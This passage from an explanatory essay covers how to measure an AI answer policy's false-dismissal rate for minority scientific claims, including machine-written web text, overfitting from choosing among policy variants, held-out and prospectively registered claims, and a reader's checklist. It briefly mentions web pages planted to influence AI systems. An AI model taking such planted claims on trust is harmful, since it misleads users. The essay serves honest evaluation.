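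Rates may also drift within one field, even when the method stays the same. Mao ran the same question-generating program, which contains no language model, at four cut-off dates between 2010 and 2024. The share of its questions that later papers engaged with ranged from 70% to 83%, though the samples were small enough for chance to explain that spread.

Faster publication should help a policy that waits for a second group. The publication rule dismissed the ulcer claim for more than three years after Warren and Marshall's 1984 study, but stopped dismissing airborne COVID-19 within months. An error rate measured on older, slower disputes may therefore overstate how often such a rule would be wrong today. But more papers don't necessarily settle a question sooner. Requarth's *AI won’t fix a broken system* quotes a comparison of AI in science to "adding lanes to a highway when the slowdown is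 actually caused by a tollbooth". If the comparison holds, there will be more papers to weigh on questions that stay open just as long, and a minority's three papers will be easier to miss.

The old evidence packs also contain almost no machine-written text. A preprint quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from zero before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In a July 2026 crawl, Pew Research Center found the same share among pages published after ChatGPT's release, but it could use only pages with a publication date in their code, which are 10% to 15% of a crawl and not a random sample. The SEO firm Graphite estimated 49.9% for new English-language articles in early 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, all three estimates rely at least partly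 on the same detection software, Pangram, so the matching 35% figures are weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would be.

The preprint also found signs that AI text makes the web less diverse in meaning. If most of the new machine-written pages restate the majority view, a policy that counts pages will dismiss minority hypotheses more often than it did in the test, and the old rate will be too low. If they repeat the minority claim, the policy will dismiss it less often, but it will also dismiss planted claims less often when machine-written pages repeat them. None of these estimates is specific to scientific disputes.

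A tester could measure this directly by adding machine-written pages to the old packs. Adding 11 such pages to a pack of 20 documents would make 35% of the pack machine-written. The model that writes them should see only the original 20 documents, or it may add later knowledge. Running the policy with and without the extra pages would show how much its error rate changes.

Methods of planting claims have changed too. The tobacco companies bought newspaper advertisements and paid for research over decades, whereas Thomas Germain needed one web page and a day. A missed-manipulation rate measured on old campaigns probably understates how often a policy will miss pages written to influence AI systems, especially once their writers have read the policy. These changes affect the false-positive rate less directly. A company that discovers it is missing planted claims will usually tighten its policy,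 and the false-positive rate measured for the lenient version will no longer apply.

### When AI answers influence the research

Researchers today may ask a chatbot whether an idea is worth pursuing, which those studying barley fungi in the 1990s could not do. If the chatbot calls the idea baseless, fewer people may work on it, and the second independent group may never appear. The rate measured on past claims would then be too low for today's claims.

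The available evidence is indirect. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million (summarised in the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*). Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.85 times as many citations as other scientists, but AI adoption is associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. That fits the worry about neglected hypotheses. But the study concerns AI tools in research, not chatbots' verdicts on disputed claims, and researchers who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

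This feedback would also make later tests of the policy understate its harm. In the earlier example of verification bias, only 6 of the 30 correct hypotheses that the policy dismissed got a verdict, so its measured rate was 12.5% instead of 30%. If the policy's own answers reduced those 6 verdicts to 3, the measured rate would fall to 3 out of 45, or 6.7%, and the policy would look almost twice as safe because it had kept more correct hypotheses from getting a verdict.

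### Choosing the policy that got lucky

A measured rate can also be too low because somebody chose the policy for its score. In finance this is called *backtest overfitting*. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, demonstrated it on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices, which no strategy can predict. They searched 8,800 combinations of four settings, such as which day of the month to buy. The best combination looked so profitable that a standard test, which didn't account for the other 8,799, gave less than a 1% chance that it was worthless.

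The same thing can happen to an answer policy. Suppose a company writes 20 policies that are equally good, each with a true false-positive rate of 25% on vindicated claims, and tries them on 40 claims. By luck some will score better than 25% and some worse. Bailey and colleagues give a formula for how far the best of *N* independent scores will typically lie from the average, measured in standard errors:

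*E*(*N*) ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N* × e))

Here γ is a constant of about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 20 policies the result is 1.90. The standard error of a 25% rate on 40 claims is √(0.25 × 0.75/40), or 6.85 percentage points. The expected best score is therefore:

25% − 1.90 × 6.85% ≈ 12%

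The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation with whole numbers of claims gives an average of 12.9%, and the best policy typically dismisses 5 of the 40. With 100 policies, the best would appear to dismiss about 9%. On new claims, each of these best policies would dismiss 25% on average.

This example assumes that the policies make their mistakes independently, which is pessimistic. Real variants often differ by only a sentence or two and fail on the same claims. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image-recognition models on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Similar models have fewer chances to get lucky in different ways, which may explain why researchers found little overfitting to ImageNet after years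 of reuse. But ImageNet's test also has 50,000 images, so luck matters far less there than with 40 claims. If the 20 policies' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the best policy's apparent and true dismissal rates would shrink by a factor of √0.5. The best policy would then appear to dismiss about 16% of genuine hypotheses, still well below the true 25%.

It is worse if the company rewrites a policy to handle the specific claims it failed on. Adding "take bacterial explanations of stomach disease seriously" will correct the policy's answer on the ulcer claim and probably nothing else.

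AI companies sometimes select among many versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The Arena let some companies publish only their best result. The researchers want it to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private variants a company may test at once. These are sensible proposals, even though several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

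### Held-out claims and a count of attempts

The usual protection is to set some claims aside before anyone writes a policy. The company develops its policies on one group of claims, chooses the best policy, and runs only that one on the *held-out* group. In the example, the chosen policy would score about 12% on the first 40 claims and about 25% on 40 fresh ones, and the company should report the 25%.

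Held-out claims provide a reliable test only while they stay unused. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, a 2015 paper, warns that people who keep checking new ideas against the same held-out data will eventually overfit to it. The paper offers an algorithm for safer reuse. With a few dozen claims, a simpler rule is to test on the held-out group once and then treat it as development material.

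In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey and colleagues still object to holding out data, because experienced researchers already know what happened in the held-out period and because splitting a small sample leaves too little on either side. Both objections apply here. Everybody who writes a policy knows how the ulcer dispute ended, and if a policy dismisses 5 of 20 held-out claims, the exact 95% confidence interval for its dismissal rate runs from 9% to 49%.

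Their alternative uses all the data many times. Applied to answer policies, it would go like this:

1. Split the claims into two halves.
2. Find the policy that does best on the first half.
3. Check whether it falls below the median policy on the second half.
4. Repeat for many different splits.

The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of splits in which the winner falls below the median. If the policies are equally good, it should be around 50%, because winning on one half doesn't predict performance on the other. A low figure suggests that the winner is really better, but the calculation needs the results of every policy the company tried, including those that did badly.

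So the company has to publish a count of variants in any case. A variant is any change of wording, threshold, model or setting that somebody ran on the claims and saw a score for. People forget or undercount variants, so software should count them. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built such software for AI-designed trading strategies. It records every strategy the AI tries and raises the standard of proof as the number grows. A strategy fixed in advance faces almost no penalty.

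Gencay also planted a strategy that used future prices. It passed all the corrections for repeated attempts because its results were far too good to be luck, so counting variants can't replace the checks for leakage.

### Registering today's disputes

A *prospective* test avoids much of this by starting before anyone knows the answer. The tester registers current contested claims, saves the evidence, records each policy's labels, and scores them once the claims are settled. The models can't have learned the verdicts in training, and nobody has to reconstruct what people knew at the time. The packs would also reflect today's machine-written text and planting methods.

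Bailey and colleagues describe an early example from finance. Two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, based on prices that didn't exist yet.

The best model for scientific claims is a set of 200 research questions that Mao froze on 17 August 2026, with 50 from each of four automatic generators. The generators drew on 9,133 astronomy papers from 2015 onwards. Mao published a hash of each file and fixed in advance both the scoring rules and the search for later papers. Only papers from 2027 to 2030 will count. The gap of four and a half months keeps out papers already on their way to publication when the questions were frozen. Nobody may run the search before 2031. If a more reliable set of outcome labels exists by then, the results must appear under both the old labels and the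 new, but Mao allows no other change.

For answer policies, each entry should contain:

- the exact claim, chosen by a published rule, and the evidence pack
- the policy's full text, the model version and its settings
- the label, the probability and the written answer
- the criteria for a verdict, the dates for checking, and the people who will check

The origin of COVID-19 could be one entry, with separate claims for the different versions of the laboratory theory.

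The main drawback is the wait for a verdict. The ulcer claim had no clear verdict until more than 12 years after Warren and Marshall's 1984 study. Manufactured claims may take longer, since the proof against the tobacco companies took four decades to come out. To test manufactured claims sooner, the tester could insert invented ones into private copies of the packs. Their origin would be certain from the start, and no user would read them.

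Few of the registered claims will be settled in time to be useful. Suppose a tester registers 300 genuine minority hypotheses, and fields settle 10% of them within five years and accept a fifth of those. That leaves six vindicated claims. If the policy dismissed one of them, the exact interval for its dismissal rate would run from below 1% to 64%. At these invented rates, the tester would have to register 2,000 hypotheses to get 40 vindicated claims. Mao's own results show how misleading small sets can be. In the first comparison, with ten questions per method, only Mao's system produced a question whose premise later research refuted. With 125 questions, a simple method that asked about highly cited results also produced such questions, 3.2% of the time.

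Choosing claims that a running trial should soon decide would give results sooner, but it would favour ideas that already have funding. Some verdicts also depend on when equipment becomes available. Mao mentions a question about the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1 that nobody could answer before the James Webb telescope observed them. If the telescope had been delayed by five years, a good question would have looked ignored.

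Quicker signals are possible. Ye and colleagues include forecasts of the next year's benchmark results, which can be scored as soon as those results appear. A tester could similarly check after two years whether a second independent group has reported data for each claim. That would give an early indication of which dismissals look doubtful, but a claim can still be wrong even if a second group has reported data for it.

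The policies will also change. OpenAI updated its Model Spec four times within a year, so by the time a dispute is settled, a label from this year may describe a policy that nobody has used for a decade. The practical solution is to run every new version on all the claims that are still open, using the saved packs, and to register its labels on the day of release. When a dispute ends, the tester can score every version that labelled the claim beforehand. The old results remain useful for judging types of rule, such as a requirement for two independent groups, because companies are likely to reuse those types in new policies.

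### A checklist for a reported rate

If a company announces that its AI system wrongly dismisses only 3% (1 of 33) of scientific ideas that later proved right, a reader should ask about six things.

1. **Sampling frame.** What rule produced the 33 claims, and how many candidates did the company exclude or find unsettled? A list of famous vindications can't support a general rate.

2. **Verdict agreement.** How often did human experts, working separately, reach the same verdict before they discussed it? Agreement between two language models is not a substitute.

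3. **Leakage controls.** Could the documents or the model's training have revealed the outcomes? Look for the share of disputes whose ending the model could name without the pack, and for results on packs with the evidence removed or reversed.

4. **Intervals.** For 1 dismissal in 33 claims, the exact 95% interval runs from below 1% to 16%. Check too that the company counted claims, not dates.

5. **Missed manipulations.** What share of manufactured claims did the same version of the policy treat as credible? Without that number, the 3% could come from a system that never dismisses anything.

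6. **Variants tried.** How many versions did the company run on these claims before choosing this one? If it tried 20 independent versions that each truly dismiss 12%, the best would score about 3% on average by luck alone. A result on held-out claims, opened once, would largely answer this question.
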